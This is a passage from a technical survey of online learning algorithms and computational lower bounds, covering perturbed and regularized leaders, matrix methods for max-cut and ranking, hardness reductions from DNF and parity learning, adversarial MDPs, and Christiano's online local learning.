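The driver also needs the travel time to be a sum over blocks. Suppose there are two bridges, and crossing both on the same trip adds an extra minute. A driver who uses both bridges on half of the days and neither on the other days has the same probability of using each bridge as a driver who alternates between them, using exactly one every day. The flow can therefore be the same for both drivers, but only the first is delayed. With delays like this on many pairs of streets, the offline problem also becomes NP-hard, at least in general road networks.

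### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

Gradient descent needs a usable description of the convex set and a way to find the nearest point in it. The algorithm in Kalai and Vempala (2005), *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, needs only an optimization oracle. The paper represents each decision as a vector d with n coordinates and the losses in round t as a vector s_t, so the learner's loss is d · s_t. For routes, n is 840, and d has a 1 for each block on the route and a 0 for every other block.

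The obvious strategy is follow-the-leader, which always plays the best decision so far. Like any deterministic learner, it can have regret of about T/2. In Kalai and Vempala's example, this happens when two experts' losses start at 0 and 1/2 and then alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their algorithm, follow-the-perturbed-leader, adds noise to make the leader less predictable. In each round:

1. The learner draws a random vector p_t, with every coordinate uniform between 0 and 1/ε.
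2. It asks the oracle for the best decision for the total s_1 + … + s_{t−1} + p_t and plays it.

The driver, in other words, adds a random delay to each block's total and takes the shortest route.

The proof compares this learner with an imaginary one that can see one round ahead and includes s_t in its total. Without noise, the imaginary learner has no regret, as a short induction shows. With noise, it has regret of at most D₁/ε, where D₁ is the largest possible difference between two decisions, summed over the coordinates. The real learner's total is uniform over a cube with sides of length 1/ε, and the imaginary learner's total is uniform over the same cube shifted by s_t. If the entries of s_t sum to at most A in absolute value, the two cubes overlap in at least a 1 − εA fraction of their volume. On the overlap both learners do equally well, and elsewhere the real one loses at most R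 more, where R bounds the loss in a single round. The total regret is therefore at most

D₁/ε + εRAT,

which equals 2√(D₁RAT) for the best ε.

On the grid, D₁ = 80, R = 40 and A = 840, so the bound is about 3,279√T minutes. This is much worse than gradient descent's bound, but each trip needs only one shortest-path computation. A lazy version has the same expected loss on any fixed sequence and reuses its noise so that the noisy total rarely changes. Over a million trips, it would recompute the route at most about 41,000 times on average.

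Because the losses are linear, the whole past fits into one vector with 840 entries. The noise acts like one more day of traffic, so the oracle can handle it unchanged. If the experts' losses were unrelated to each other, the learner would need separate noise for each of the 1.4 × 10^11 routes. Kalai and Vempala note that their method does not cover investment portfolios, because running totals are not enough to evaluate a portfolio.

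The method applies whenever losses add up and there is a fast offline algorithm. For example, Kalai and Vempala use it to maintain a binary search tree without knowing which items people will look up. There are exponentially many trees, but dynamic programming finds the best one for given lookup frequencies in time quadratic in the number of items. Hannan's 1957 strategy used a similar idea, but according to Hazan's *Lecture Notes* (2019), machine learning researchers overlooked his work for many years.

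### Follow-the-regularized-leader

Instead of adding noise, a learner can add a fixed penalty that keeps it from changing its decision too quickly. Follow-the-regularized-leader plays the point x in a convex set that minimizes

η (g_1 + … + g_t) · x + R(x),

where g_1, …, g_t are the past gradients and R is now a strongly convex function, the regularizer. Hazan bounds the regret by the sum of two terms. One is the total of g_t · (x_t − x_{t+1}), which is small if the learner moves slowly. The other is (R(u) − R(x_1))/η, the price of favoring points with a low penalty.

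Many known algorithms are special cases of this scheme. If R is half the squared distance from a starting point, the result is a form of gradient descent. If the set contains all probability distributions over N experts and R is the negative entropy, Σ x_i ln x_i, the result is exactly Hedge. Hazan's general theorem then gives a bound of 2√(2T ln N), four times the best bound for Hedge. Designing an online algorithm with this scheme means choosing a convex set and a regularizer. Like gradient descent, the scheme needs convex losses because it replaces each loss with its gradient.

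### Exponential weights without the list

For some classes, a learner can run Hedge itself without listing the experts. Let L_e be the total time on block e so far. A route's weight is then the product of exp(−ηL_e) over its blocks. Let Z(v) be the total weight of all ways to get from intersection v to the destination, with Z = 1 at the destination. Starting there and working backwards, the driver can compute every Z(v) from the rule

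Z(v) = Σ exp(−ηL_e) Z(w),

where the sum runs over the blocks e that lead from v to a next intersection w. To draw a route, the driver leaves v along block e with probability exp(−ηL_e) Z(w)/Z(v). This produces each route with exactly Hedge's probability, and the computation uses each of the 840 blocks once. Kalai and Vempala credit an efficient method of this kind to Eiji Takimoto and Manfred Warmuth.

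| Algorithm on the street grid | Regret bound in minutes | Average excess per trip after a million trips | Main work per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, listing all routes | 143√T | 9 seconds | 1.4 × 10^11 weight updates |
| Hedge, sampling block by block | 143√T | 9 seconds | one pass over 840 blocks |
| Online gradient descent | 259√T | 16 seconds | one step and one projection |
| Follow-the-perturbed-leader | 3,279√T | 3.3 minutes | one shortest-path computation |

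As in the labeling game with one item per round, Hedge needs only independent coin flips on the hypercube, where an expert is any subset of n objects and its loss is the sum of its members' losses, each between −1 and 1. If L_i is the total loss of object i so far, Hedge includes object i with probability 1/(1 + exp(ηL_i)). Still, *Towards minimax policies for online linear optimization with bandit feedback* (2012) described it as unknown whether one could sample from exponential weights in polynomial time on the closely related cube with coordinates −1 and 1.

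In 2018, *Exponential Weights on the Hypercube in Polynomial Time* showed that exponential weights can run in polynomial time on both cubes. It also showed that follow-the-regularized-leader with an entropy regularizer and follow-the-perturbed-leader with logistic noise are the same algorithm on this problem. The product form also improves the regret bound, because it splits the game into n separate games with two experts each, whose regrets add up to at most 2n√(T ln 2). For 100 objects, this bound is ten times lower than the one from analyzing all 2^100 subsets together. No algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than n√T.

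### Online max-cut

Online max-cut is a simple case of the labeling game with pairs of items, where the product form no longer holds. It has n vertices, and the experts are the cuts, which are the ways to divide the vertices into two groups. In each round:

1. The adversary names two vertices, i and j.
2. The learner outputs a number ŷ between −1 and 1, which means that it predicts "different groups" with probability (1 + ŷ)/2.
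3. The adversary reveals y = 1 for "different" or y = −1 for "same", and the learner's loss is the probability that its prediction was wrong, (1 − ŷy)/2.

The best cut in hindsight is the one that maximizes the total weight of the pairs it separates, where a pair's weight is the sum of its past values of y. Finding this cut is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so a learner cannot call a fast oracle. Hedge over all the cuts is inefficient, but its regret bound is √(nT ln 2 / 2), which is 589 for 100 vertices and 10,000 rounds, the same as in the labeling game.

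A learner could treat each pair of vertices as a separate game with two experts. This is fast, but with 4,950 pairs the bound rises to about 4,140, and random guessing makes only 5,000 mistakes on average.

Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Online Matrix Prediction*, found an efficient algorithm with regret of order √(n log n · T). The algorithm uses matrices instead of cuts. We can write a cut as a vector w with entry 1 for each vertex in one group and −1 for each vertex in the other. The matrix wwᵀ then has 1 for every pair in the same group and −1 for every pair in different groups, so the cut's prediction for a pair is minus the corresponding entry.

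Every matrix of this kind is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀXz ≥ 0 for every vector z, and has ones on its diagonal. The learner can choose any n × n positive semidefinite matrix X whose diagonal entries are at most 1. This larger set is convex, and efficient algorithms can optimize over it. The learner predicts ŷ = −X_ij, so its loss is (1 + yX_ij)/2, which is linear in X. Written in terms of w, the loss contains a product of two unknowns.

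The learner can now use follow-the-regularized-leader with a matrix version of entropy. It starts with the identity matrix, which means predicting every pair of distinct vertices with a fair coin flip. After each round it forms a matrix L_t with y/2 in positions (i, j) and (j, i) and zeros elsewhere. It then computes exp(log X_t − ηL_t) and moves to the allowed matrix closest to the result, as measured by a matrix form of relative entropy. If the two vertices are in different groups, this lowers their entry, so the learner becomes more likely to predict "different" for them.

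The general theorem of Hazan and colleagues for such updates, applied to these matrices, bounds the regret by

ηT/4 + (n ln n)/(2η),

which is √(nT ln n / 2) for the best η. The only difference from Hedge's bound is that ln n replaces ln 2. Hazan and colleagues use a matrix twice as large, which also covers other problems, and state the bound as 2√(n log n · T). In the example with 100 vertices, the smaller matrix gives a bound of about 1,520. They also prove that every learner, however slow, has regret of at least √(nT/16) on some sequence, or 250 in the example. An update takes roughly n³ steps. Christiano's 2014 algorithm removes the logarithmic factor by using a different regularizer, the log-determinant.

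### Why NP-hardness does not apply

A positive semidefinite matrix X with ones on its diagonal assigns a unit vector to each vertex, and X_ij is the inner product of the vectors for i and j. In a cut, each vector points in one of two opposite directions. Other matrices can use more directions, which allows predictions that no cut can make.

Suppose there are three vertices, the pairs take turns, and the adversary always answers "different". Any cut puts at least two of the vertices in the same group, so it gets at least one of the three pairs wrong and loses at least 1/3 per round on average. The same bound holds for a random choice of cut. The learner can do better by using three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. Each inner product is −1/2, so the learner predicts "different" with probability 3/4 for every pair, and its expected loss is only 1/4 per round.

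If the learner had to commit to a cut before seeing the pair, achieving low regret would be NP-hard. To find a maximum cut in a graph with m edges, we could show the learner T random edges and always answer "different". If a polynomial-time learner matched Hedge's regret bound, its cut in a randomly chosen round would fall short of the maximum by at most m√(n ln 2 / (2T)) edges on average. Once T is at least 2 ln 2 · nm², this is at most half an edge. The shortfall is a whole number, so the cut is optimal with probability at least 1/2, and repeating the procedure would give NP = RP. For this version of the game, Kalai and Vempala settled for a weaker guarantee, which compares the learner to a constant fraction of the best cut's score. Regret measured this way is called α-regret.

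The same argument fails for the matrix learner because its predictions do not come from a cut that we could read off. We can't tell from its total loss how good the best cut is either, because low regret only guarantees that the learner does almost as well as the best cut, and it can do better, as it does on the triangle. Christiano (2014), in *Online Local Learning via Semidefinite Programming*, describes this approach as "cutting out the middle man", since a learner that only has to answer questions about pairs does not need a cut.

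Ranking is a more striking case because low regret was "widely considered intractable", as Hazan and colleagues write. In each round the learner predicts which of two teams will win, and the experts are all the possible rankings of n teams. Finding the best ranking in hindsight is NP-hard, and in 2012 Varun Kanade and Thomas Steinke tried to prove that achieving low regret is hard too, by a reduction from a restricted version of learning halfspaces with noisy labels. Hazan and colleagues instead gave an efficient algorithm with regret of order √(n log³ n · T), compared with √(n log n · T) for Hedge over all rankings.

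Their method works for any class of matrices that are differences of two positive semidefinite matrices. If the diagonal entries of those two matrices are at most β, their traces (sums of diagonal entries) add up to at most τ, and the loss changes by at most G per unit change in the prediction, the regret is at most 2G√(βτ ln(2p) T), where p is the size of the matrices after they are made symmetric. For cuts, β is 1 and τ is n. For rankings, β is of order log n and τ is of order n log n.

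Online learning is therefore not necessarily hard just because it is hard to find the best expert. An improper learner's predictions may not match any expert, and a reduction has to solve the hard problem using only those predictions. The predictions still reveal whether the labels are predictable, as in the argument for pseudorandom functions, so a lower bound can start from a problem in which it is hard to distinguish structured labels from noise.

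## 2012 to 2016: regret bounds that would solve hard learning problems

The matrix learner can compete with the best ranking of teams because each round involves only two of them. Competing with the best ranking becomes much harder when a round can involve any number of candidates. Kanade and Steinke (2012), in *Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts*, proved that an efficient learner with low regret in this game would also solve a learning problem that has been open since 1984. They knew of no earlier regret lower bound for an experts or bandit problem that relied on a computational assumption, although such bounds existed for online learning of classifiers. They encoded a hard learning problem as an online game, and other researchers soon applied this method to routing, matching and planning.

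### Sleeping experts

Suppose a website shows one ad beside each search result. It has n ads, but only some of them match a given search and still have money in their budgets. In each round:

1. The adversary announces which ads are available.
2. The learner picks one of them.
3. The adversary reveals the loss of every available ad.

The comparator is a fixed ranking of all n ads, which shows the highest-ranked available ad in each round. The unavailable ads are the "sleeping experts", but the learner competes with the n! rankings. Hedge over all rankings has regret of at most √(T ln(n!) / 2) after T rounds. With 100 ads and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 1,349, but Hedge would need about 10^158 weights, one for each ranking.

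In 2008, Robert Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if the learner in this game must draw a ranking before it sees which ads are available, no efficient learner has low regret unless NP = RP. This result covers only proper learners, and they left open whether an efficient learner that looks at the available ads first could succeed.

### Turning disjunctions into rankings

A disjunction is an OR of variables and negated variables, such as "x_1 is 1 or x_3 is 0". When some disjunction labels every example correctly, learning it is easy. In agnostic learning the labels can be arbitrary, and the learner must make almost as few mistakes as the best disjunction, which may make many.

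Kanade and Steinke showed how to use any sleeping-experts learner for agnostic learning of disjunctions over n variables. Their game has 2n + 1 actions: O_i and Z_i for each variable x_i, and one extra action, ⊥. For each example x with label y, the reduction does the following:

1. It makes ⊥ available, along with O_i for every i with x_i = 1 and Z_i for every i with x_i = 0.
2. It lets the learner pick an action and predicts 0 if the learner picks ⊥ and 1 otherwise.
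3. It sees the label y. If y = 1, it gives ⊥ a loss of 1 and the other available actions a loss of 0. If y = 0, it does the opposite.

The learner's total loss is then the number of wrong predictions. For the disjunction "x_1 is 1 or x_3 is 0", a matching ranking starts with O_1, Z_3, ⊥. On the example (0, 1, 1), both O_1 and Z_3 are unavailable, so the ranking plays ⊥ and predicts 0, as the disjunction does. On any example that satisfies the disjunction, O_1 or Z_3 is available, so the ranking predicts 1. Every disjunction has a ranking that makes the same predictions, so the learner's regret against the best disjunction is at most its regret against the best ranking.

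Online-to-batch conversion then gives an efficient agnostic learner for random examples, although an improper one.

The reduction needs the adversary to link availability and losses, because availability encodes the example x and the losses encode its label. Efficient learners with low regret exist if either the losses or the availability is random and the adversary controls only the other. *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Wei and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary control both. Its algorithms are efficient but have only approximate regret bounds, which compare the learner's loss with a multiple of the best ranking's loss.

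### Learning DNF formulas

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs. For example, a bank might flag a payment if it is large and goes abroad, or if it comes from a new device and the password was recently reset. Leslie Valiant asked in 1984 whether an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn all DNF formulas of polynomial size. The fastest algorithm Kanade and Steinke cite, by Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio, takes time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors.

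An efficient agnostic learner for disjunctions would settle Valiant's question because it could be used to learn DNF formulas. Suppose a DNF formula has s terms (the ANDs) and half of the examples have label 1. Each of these satisfies at least one term, so some term is true on at least 1/s of them. That term is never true on an example with label 0, so using it alone as a predictor gives an error of at most 1/2 − 1/(2s), which is 49% for 50 terms. An agnostic learner for ANDs would find a rule slightly better than guessing, and boosting would combine such rules into an accurate predictor. If the two labels are not equally common, either a single term or a constant prediction still has an advantage of order 1/s. The negation of an AND is an OR, so an agnostic learner for disjunctions also works if we flip the labels.

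The lower bound for sleeping experts depends on the assumption that DNF formulas are hard to learn. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports that proper PAC learning of DNF formulas is impossible in polynomial time unless NP = RP. But this does not rule out improper learners, the kind the reduction produces.

Evidence that improper learning is hard came after Kanade and Steinke's paper. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) cites a 2016 proof by Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz that learning DNF is hard if no efficient algorithm can certify that typical random K-SAT formulas (large sets of random constraints on K variables each) have no solution. Daniely and Gal Vardi later based the hardness on local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. *Learning to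 Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives a precise version of their result. Under that assumption, for every fixed t there is a family of DNF formulas with a constant number of terms that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from n^t examples, even to an error rate slightly below 1/2.

Agnostic learning of disjunctions could be harder than DNF learning, and for a long time the known algorithms for it were slower. Kanade and Steinke cited a running time of 2^Õ(√n). *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2025) reduced this to 2^Õ(n^(1/3)), which matches the running time for DNF but is still far from polynomial. The algorithm handles examples with at most n^(2/3) ones by fitting low-degree polynomials. For examples with more ones, it guesses an example that the best disjunction labels 0. Each correct guess rules out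 more than n^(2/3) variables, so about n^(1/3) correct guesses are enough.

### Routes with closed roads

The comparator in Kanade and Steinke's game is a ranking. A weaker benchmark, per-action regret, compares the learner with each single action only over the rounds in which that action is available. For d actions with no further structure, an efficient 1997 algorithm by Yoav Freund and colleagues has per-action regret of order √(T log d). In 2015, Wouter Koolen and colleagues asked whether an efficient learner could achieve a similar guarantee for routes when some roads close every day. Their learner competes with each route on the days when all of its roads are open.

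Kale, Lee and Pál (2015), in *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, showed that this is also at least as hard as learning DNF. Their graph is a chain with one link for each variable x_i and one final link. Each variable's link has three parallel roads: one open only when x_i = 0, one open only when x_i = 1, and one always open. The final link has two roads, one for predicting 0 and one for predicting 1. The losses along a route add up to 1 if its prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise.

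No single route behaves like a disjunction on every example, but a small group of routes does. For three variables and the disjunction "x_1 is 1 or x_3 is 0", the group has three members:

| Road for x_1 | Road for x_2 | Road for x_3 | Route is open when | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open if x_1 = 1 | always open | always open | x_1 = 1 | 1 |
| open if x_1 = 0 | always open | open if x_3 = 0 | x_1 = 0 and x_3 = 0 | 1 |
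| open if x_1 = 0 | always open | open if x_3 = 1 | x_1 = 0 and x_3 = 1 | 0 |

Exactly one of the three routes is open on any example, and its prediction matches the disjunction's. The learner's regret against the disjunction is therefore at most the sum of its regrets against the three routes. With n variables, a group has at most n + 1 routes, so an efficient learner with low per-action regret would be an efficient agnostic learner for disjunctions.

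The argument works for any problem that satisfies two conditions. First, the problem must contain 3n + 2 elements that correspond to the roads, and every way of picking one element from each link must be a legal action. Second, every legal action must contain at least n + 1 of these elements. Kale and colleagues spread the losses over all 3n + 2 elements so that an action can't avoid its loss by leaving out both elements of the final link.

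Choosing k = n + 1 items from a set of 3n + 2 is an example, since any k items are a legal choice. The same chain of roads works for spanning trees, which connect all points of a network without loops, because every spanning tree of the chain is a route. Kale and colleagues also give constructions for bipartite matching, minimum cut and truncated permutations (ordered lists of the top k items). All of these problems have efficient low-regret learners when every element is always available.

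The hard instances of disjunction learning consist of independent random examples, so the closures and losses in these reductions can also come from one fixed joint distribution, drawn independently each round. The difficulty again comes from the dependence between closures and losses. If they are independent of each other, efficient learners with low regret exist even when an adversary chooses one of the two.

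### Learning parity with noise

Another hard learning problem is learning parity with noise. The parity of a bit string on a set S of positions is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. The learner must find a secret, uniformly random S from uniformly random strings of n bits, each labeled with its parity on S, except that each label is wrong with a fixed probability θ below 1/2. The usual assumption, stated in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), is that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm finds S with constant probability when n is large.

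Without noise the problem is easy, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination can recover S from somewhat more than n of them. With noise, adding many equations together makes the result unreliable. A sum of m labels is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2θ)^m / 2. With n = 1,000 and θ = 1/8, elimination typically adds about 500 labels, and the advantage over a coin flip is below 10^−62.

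The fastest known algorithms for the problem need close to exponential time, and cryptographers rely on this. *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (Shiu, 2026) lists HQC and Classic McEliece, two encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, as depending on the problem for their security.

An efficient online learner with low regret against all 2^n parities would solve learning parity with noise. The correct parity errs on a θ fraction of the examples, so after enough rounds the learner's error rate is only slightly above θ. Online-to-batch conversion turns the learner into a single rule h. If h disagrees with the correct parity on a q fraction of all strings, its error rate on noisy labels is θ + q(1 − 2θ). With θ = 1/8, a regret of 0.075 per round therefore means that h matches the parity on 90% of strings. A regret bound of n√T reaches this level after about 180n²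 rounds.

To test whether position i is in S, we compare h(x) with h(x′), where x′ is x with bit i flipped. The parity changes exactly when i is in S. Both predictions are right at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over several random strings gives the answer.

### Adversarial Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a decision-maker moving between states. In each state, the decision-maker picks an action, which determines its loss and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. In an adversarial MDP, the adversary can change the losses and transition probabilities over time, and the comparator is the best fixed policy.

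If computing time is unlimited, the learner can run Hedge with the policies as experts. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and the learner plays K episodes of H steps each. There are A^(HS) deterministic policies that choose an action based on the step and the current state, and an episode's loss is at most H, so Hedge's regret is at most √(H³SK ln A / 2). Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) proved in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

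Without episodes, a bad choice can also affect the learner's later states. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) limits this effect by assuming that the influence of the starting state fades at some minimum speed under every policy. The learner rarely changes its policy, and its regret against N policies is of order √(T ln N), regardless of the number of states. It is efficient if N is polynomial and it can compute each policy's expected loss.

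They also showed that no efficient learner can compete with all policies if parities are hard to learn, even in a special case, the shortest-path game on graphs that change every round. Each example x of n bits becomes a road with two lanes, a and b, and n steps. The learner starts in lane a. The reduction works as follows:

1. At step i, the learner can switch lanes if x_i = 1 and must stay in its lane if x_i = 0.
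2. After step n, the reduction predicts 0 if the learner is in lane a and 1 if it is in lane b.
3. The label y then sets the final loss, which is y in lane a and 1 − y in lane b. All earlier steps are free.

The learner's loss in each round is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. For any set S, there is a policy that switches lanes at every step in S where switching is possible. Switching is possible at step i only when x_i = 1, so the policy ends in lane b if and only if the parity of x on S is 1. For example, with x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and S = {1, 2, 5}, the policy switches at steps 1 and 5 and ends in lane a, which matches the parity of 0. The policy's total loss equals the number of mistakes that the parity makes.

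A learner with low regret against all policies therefore has low regret against all parities. For 1,000 bits and a million rounds, Hedge over the 2^1,000 parities would have regret at most about 18,600, while guessing at random would lead to about 500,000 mistakes.

A 2004 claim of hardness was wrong and was retracted. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013) pointed out in a first version of their paper that the 2004 proof assumed the learner fixes a whole deterministic policy before seeing its state, when it only has to choose an action for the state it is in. That version left the question of hardness open. The published version answered it with the parity reduction, which does not make this assumption.

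As with sleeping experts, the hardness result requires the adversary to control both the graphs and the losses. Efficient learners exist if either is random and only the other is adversarial. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also gave an efficient learner whose regret grows like √T times the number of different graphs. This is useful if the adversary uses only a few graphs, but in the parity reduction nearly every round can have a new one.

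*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) reused the two lanes in a two-player game, where the opponent's moves encode the example. If learning parity with noise is hard, so is finding a best response to an opponent whose moves may depend on the history of play.

### Environments that are only partly adversarial

Real environments rarely change completely from one episode to the next. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) gave algorithms with regret of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how adversarial the transitions are. But C can be as large as T, and according to Schlisselberg and colleagues, this happens even if the adversary controls only one step of every episode.

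Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore let the adversary control the transitions at Λ steps of each episode, while the other steps follow fixed, unknown probabilities. The learner sees only its own path and losses. If all steps were adversarial, this limited feedback would force regret exponential in H on any learner, however slow. With Λ known adversarial steps, their first algorithm has regret of order

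H S^Λ √(K S A^(Λ+1)),

up to logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow exponentially with Λ. This holds even against policies that remember the whole episode.

Earlier algorithms optimize the probability that a policy visits each state, but an adversarial step can change this probability in every episode. The new algorithm tracks the probability of reaching a state given what happened at the adversarial steps. This probability depends only on the policy and the fixed steps, so for a given policy it stays the same across episodes, and the learner can optimize it as usual. The running time is polynomial in S^Λ, A^Λ, K and H.

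If the adversarial steps are consecutive and the comparator looks only at the current state, a second, inefficient algorithm replaces the factor S^Λ with a fixed power of S. Schlisselberg and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could match its regret in time polynomial in S, H, K and A^Λ. They also ask whether a learner that sees all transitions and losses after each episode could reach the optimal regret in time exponential only in Λ. Some such dependence on Λ is unavoidable if parities are hard to learn, because the two-lane road has one adversarial step per bit, so an algorithm with running time polynomial in Λ could learn them.

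Parity with noise also gives a result for environments that do not change. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) studied an agent that sees complex observations, such as images, generated by a small number of hidden states. They compared how hard it is to learn to reach all the states with how hard it is to learn to predict a label from an observation. In a simplified version of their construction, each observation hides its state behind a parity with noise 1/2 − δ.

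In prediction, the training labels give direct information about the state, and the remaining problem has noise 1/2 − δ, up to a constant factor on δ. An exploring agent has no labels and can only compare two observations from the same episode, which raises the noise to 1/2 − 2δ². With δ = 0.01, this is 49.98% instead of about 49%. Golowich and colleagues assume that the time to learn parities grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ, which makes exploration harder than prediction. They also had to prove that parities stay hard to learn when the noise is weakly dependent within small batches of examples, because observations in one episode depend on each other.

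### Why these reductions give no sharp rates

The reductions for sleeping experts and adversarial MDPs rule out efficient learners with regret bounds of the form p(n) · T^(1−c), where p is any polynomial and c > 0 is any constant. The method therefore can't be used on problems where an efficient learner already achieves a bound of this form and the question is whether its regret could be lower.

For example, a learner with regret √(nT) needs n/ε² rounds to get within ε of the best expert on random examples, and a learner with regret n³√T needs n⁶/ε². Both are polynomial, so either learner would contradict the assumption that DNF formulas or parities are hard to learn. If the slower rate is achievable, the game cannot encode a problem of this kind, and the assumption gives no evidence against the faster rate.

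Suppose at most k of the n ads are available in each round, where k is a constant. An efficient learner can run a separate copy of Hedge for every possible set of available ads, which gives regret of order √(n^k T) over T rounds. Hedge over rankings has regret of at most order √(n log n · T), and for k = 2 the matrix learner nearly matches this bound. For k ≥ 3, Kanade and Steinke knew of no efficient learner with a better regret bound than the separate copies.

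Their reduction still applies to this game, using disjunctions without negations on strings that have at most k − 1 ones. Given enough examples, an efficient algorithm can learn these by memorizing the most common label of each string. With k = 4 and n = 1,000, there are about 167 million such strings, while an algorithm with unlimited time needs only on the order of 1,000 examples for a fixed accuracy. A lower bound here would have to show that no efficient algorithm can learn from many fewer examples than memorizing takes, so it would need an assumption about a problem that is easy with many examples and hard with few.

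## 2014 and 2015: predicting pairs of labels and the planted clique problem

In 2015, Awasthi and colleagues proved a lower bound for the labeling game with pairs of items, using an assumption of this kind about planted cliques in random graphs. Planted cliques are easy to detect when large and seem hard to detect when small. The bound nearly matches the regret of an efficient algorithm that Christiano published in 2014.

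### Online local learning

Christiano called the game online local learning, because the learner never has to label all the items at once and only answers questions about two of them at a time. There are n items and L possible labels. In each round:

1. The adversary names two items, i and j.
2. The learner picks a label for each of them, possibly at random.
3. The adversary reveals a payoff between −1 and 1 for each of the L² pairs of labels, and the learner receives the payoff of the pair it picked.

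The comparator is the best fixed labeling of all n items, and regret is its total payoff minus the learner's expected total payoff. The labels could be topics of documents or skill levels of teams. Online max-cut is the case with two labels in which the payoff depends only on whether the labels are equal. Ranking n teams is another case, with L = n labels for the positions in the ranking.

Hedge over all L^n labelings has regret of order √(nT log L) but is far too slow. A fast alternative treats each pair of items as a separate game with L² experts. If the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the regrets of these games add up to at most n√(T ln L / 2), about √n times Hedge's bound. The bound is larger because this method does not use the fact that an item has the same label in every pair.

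Finding the best labeling in hindsight is NP-hard, but with two labels an efficient learner can still predict almost as well as the best labeling. In *Open Problem*, Christiano (2014) asked "how general is this phenomenon?" For online local learning, the open question was how an efficient learner's regret must depend on the number of labels, L.

### Pseudodistributions

Hedge draws its labeling from a probability distribution over L^n labelings. The expected payoff in a round depends only on the probability that item i has label a and item j has label b, and there are only (nL)² such numbers. Christiano's learner works with these numbers directly. It keeps them in a matrix A with one row and one column for every combination of an item and a label. The matrix must satisfy three conditions:

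- No entry is negative.
- For every pair of items, the L × L block of entries for that pair sums to 1.
- The whole matrix is positive semidefinite.

When the adversary names items i and j, the learner draws the two labels from the block for that pair.

Christiano calls such a matrix a pseudodistribution, because its probabilities may not come from any random labeling. In the triangle example for online max-cut, a pseudodistribution can give each of the three pairs a 3/4 probability of having different labels. In a real random labeling with two labels, the three probabilities add up to at most 2.

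Every real random labeling satisfies the third condition. Let v be the vector that has a 1 for each item's chosen label and a 0 elsewhere. Then A is the average of vvᵀ, so zᵀAz is the average of (z · v)², which cannot be negative. Without this condition, the blocks would be unconnected, and the learner would again be playing a separate game for each pair. Christiano notes that its regret would then be at least of order √(n²T).

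The set of these matrices is convex and contains every fixed labeling, so a learner with low regret against the best matrix also has low regret against the best labeling.

### The log-determinant regularizer

To choose its matrix, the learner uses follow-the-regularized-leader. In each round it picks the matrix A that maximizes

η · (total payoff of A so far) + R(A).

If it could store a full distribution over labelings, R could be the entropy, and the algorithm would be Hedge. But the probabilities for pairs do not determine the entropy. Christiano's solution was to use an upper bound on it. Among all distributions with given second moments (the average products of pairs of variables), the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Up to a constant, the entropy of a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ is half the logarithm of the determinant of Σ. Christiano treated A as a table of second moments and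 chose

R(A) = ln det(LA + I),

where the identity matrix I makes up for comparing a discrete distribution with a continuous one.

Follow-the-regularized-leader has regret at most of order √(DγT), where D is the difference between the largest and smallest values of R, and γ measures how much one round's payoffs can change the learner's choice. γ is smaller when R curves more sharply.

To bound D, we use two properties of A. It has no negative eigenvalues, so all nL eigenvalues of LA + I are at least 1 and R(A) is at least 0. Its diagonal entries add up to at most n, so the eigenvalues of LA + I average at most 2. Their product is then largest when they all equal 2, which gives R(A) ≤ nL ln 2.

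Christiano bounded γ by comparing Gaussians. If two matrices differ by δ in their payoff for some round, the corresponding Gaussians differ by at least order δ/L in total variation distance. Therefore γ is at most of order L², and the regret is at most of order √(nL · L² · T) = √(nL³T). For a fixed number of labels, this matches Hedge up to a constant.

Christiano believed that a better analysis would give √(nLT), and Awasthi and colleagues proved this for the same algorithm. They computed the second derivatives of R exactly. Each entry of the inverse of the second-derivative matrix is a product of two entries of LA + I, divided by L². The payoffs of one round involve only one block and lie between −1 and 1, so γ is at most (S/L)², where S is the sum of the entries in a block of LA + I. The block of A sums to 1, so LA contributes L to S, and the identity matrix adds at most L. So S is at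 most 2L, γ is at most 4, and the regret is of order √(nLT).

For 100 labels, ignoring constants, Christiano's original bound is 1,000√(nT), the improved bound is 10√(nT) and Hedge's is about 2.1√(nT).

The remaining factor comes from D. The entropy of an actual distribution over labelings is at most n ln L, but the log-determinant can be as large as nL ln 2. As Christiano explains, the Gaussian treats "item i has label a" and "item i has label b" as separate events, although an item can have only one label. He thought it "quite likely" that some other regularizer on the same set of matrices would reach √(nT log L).

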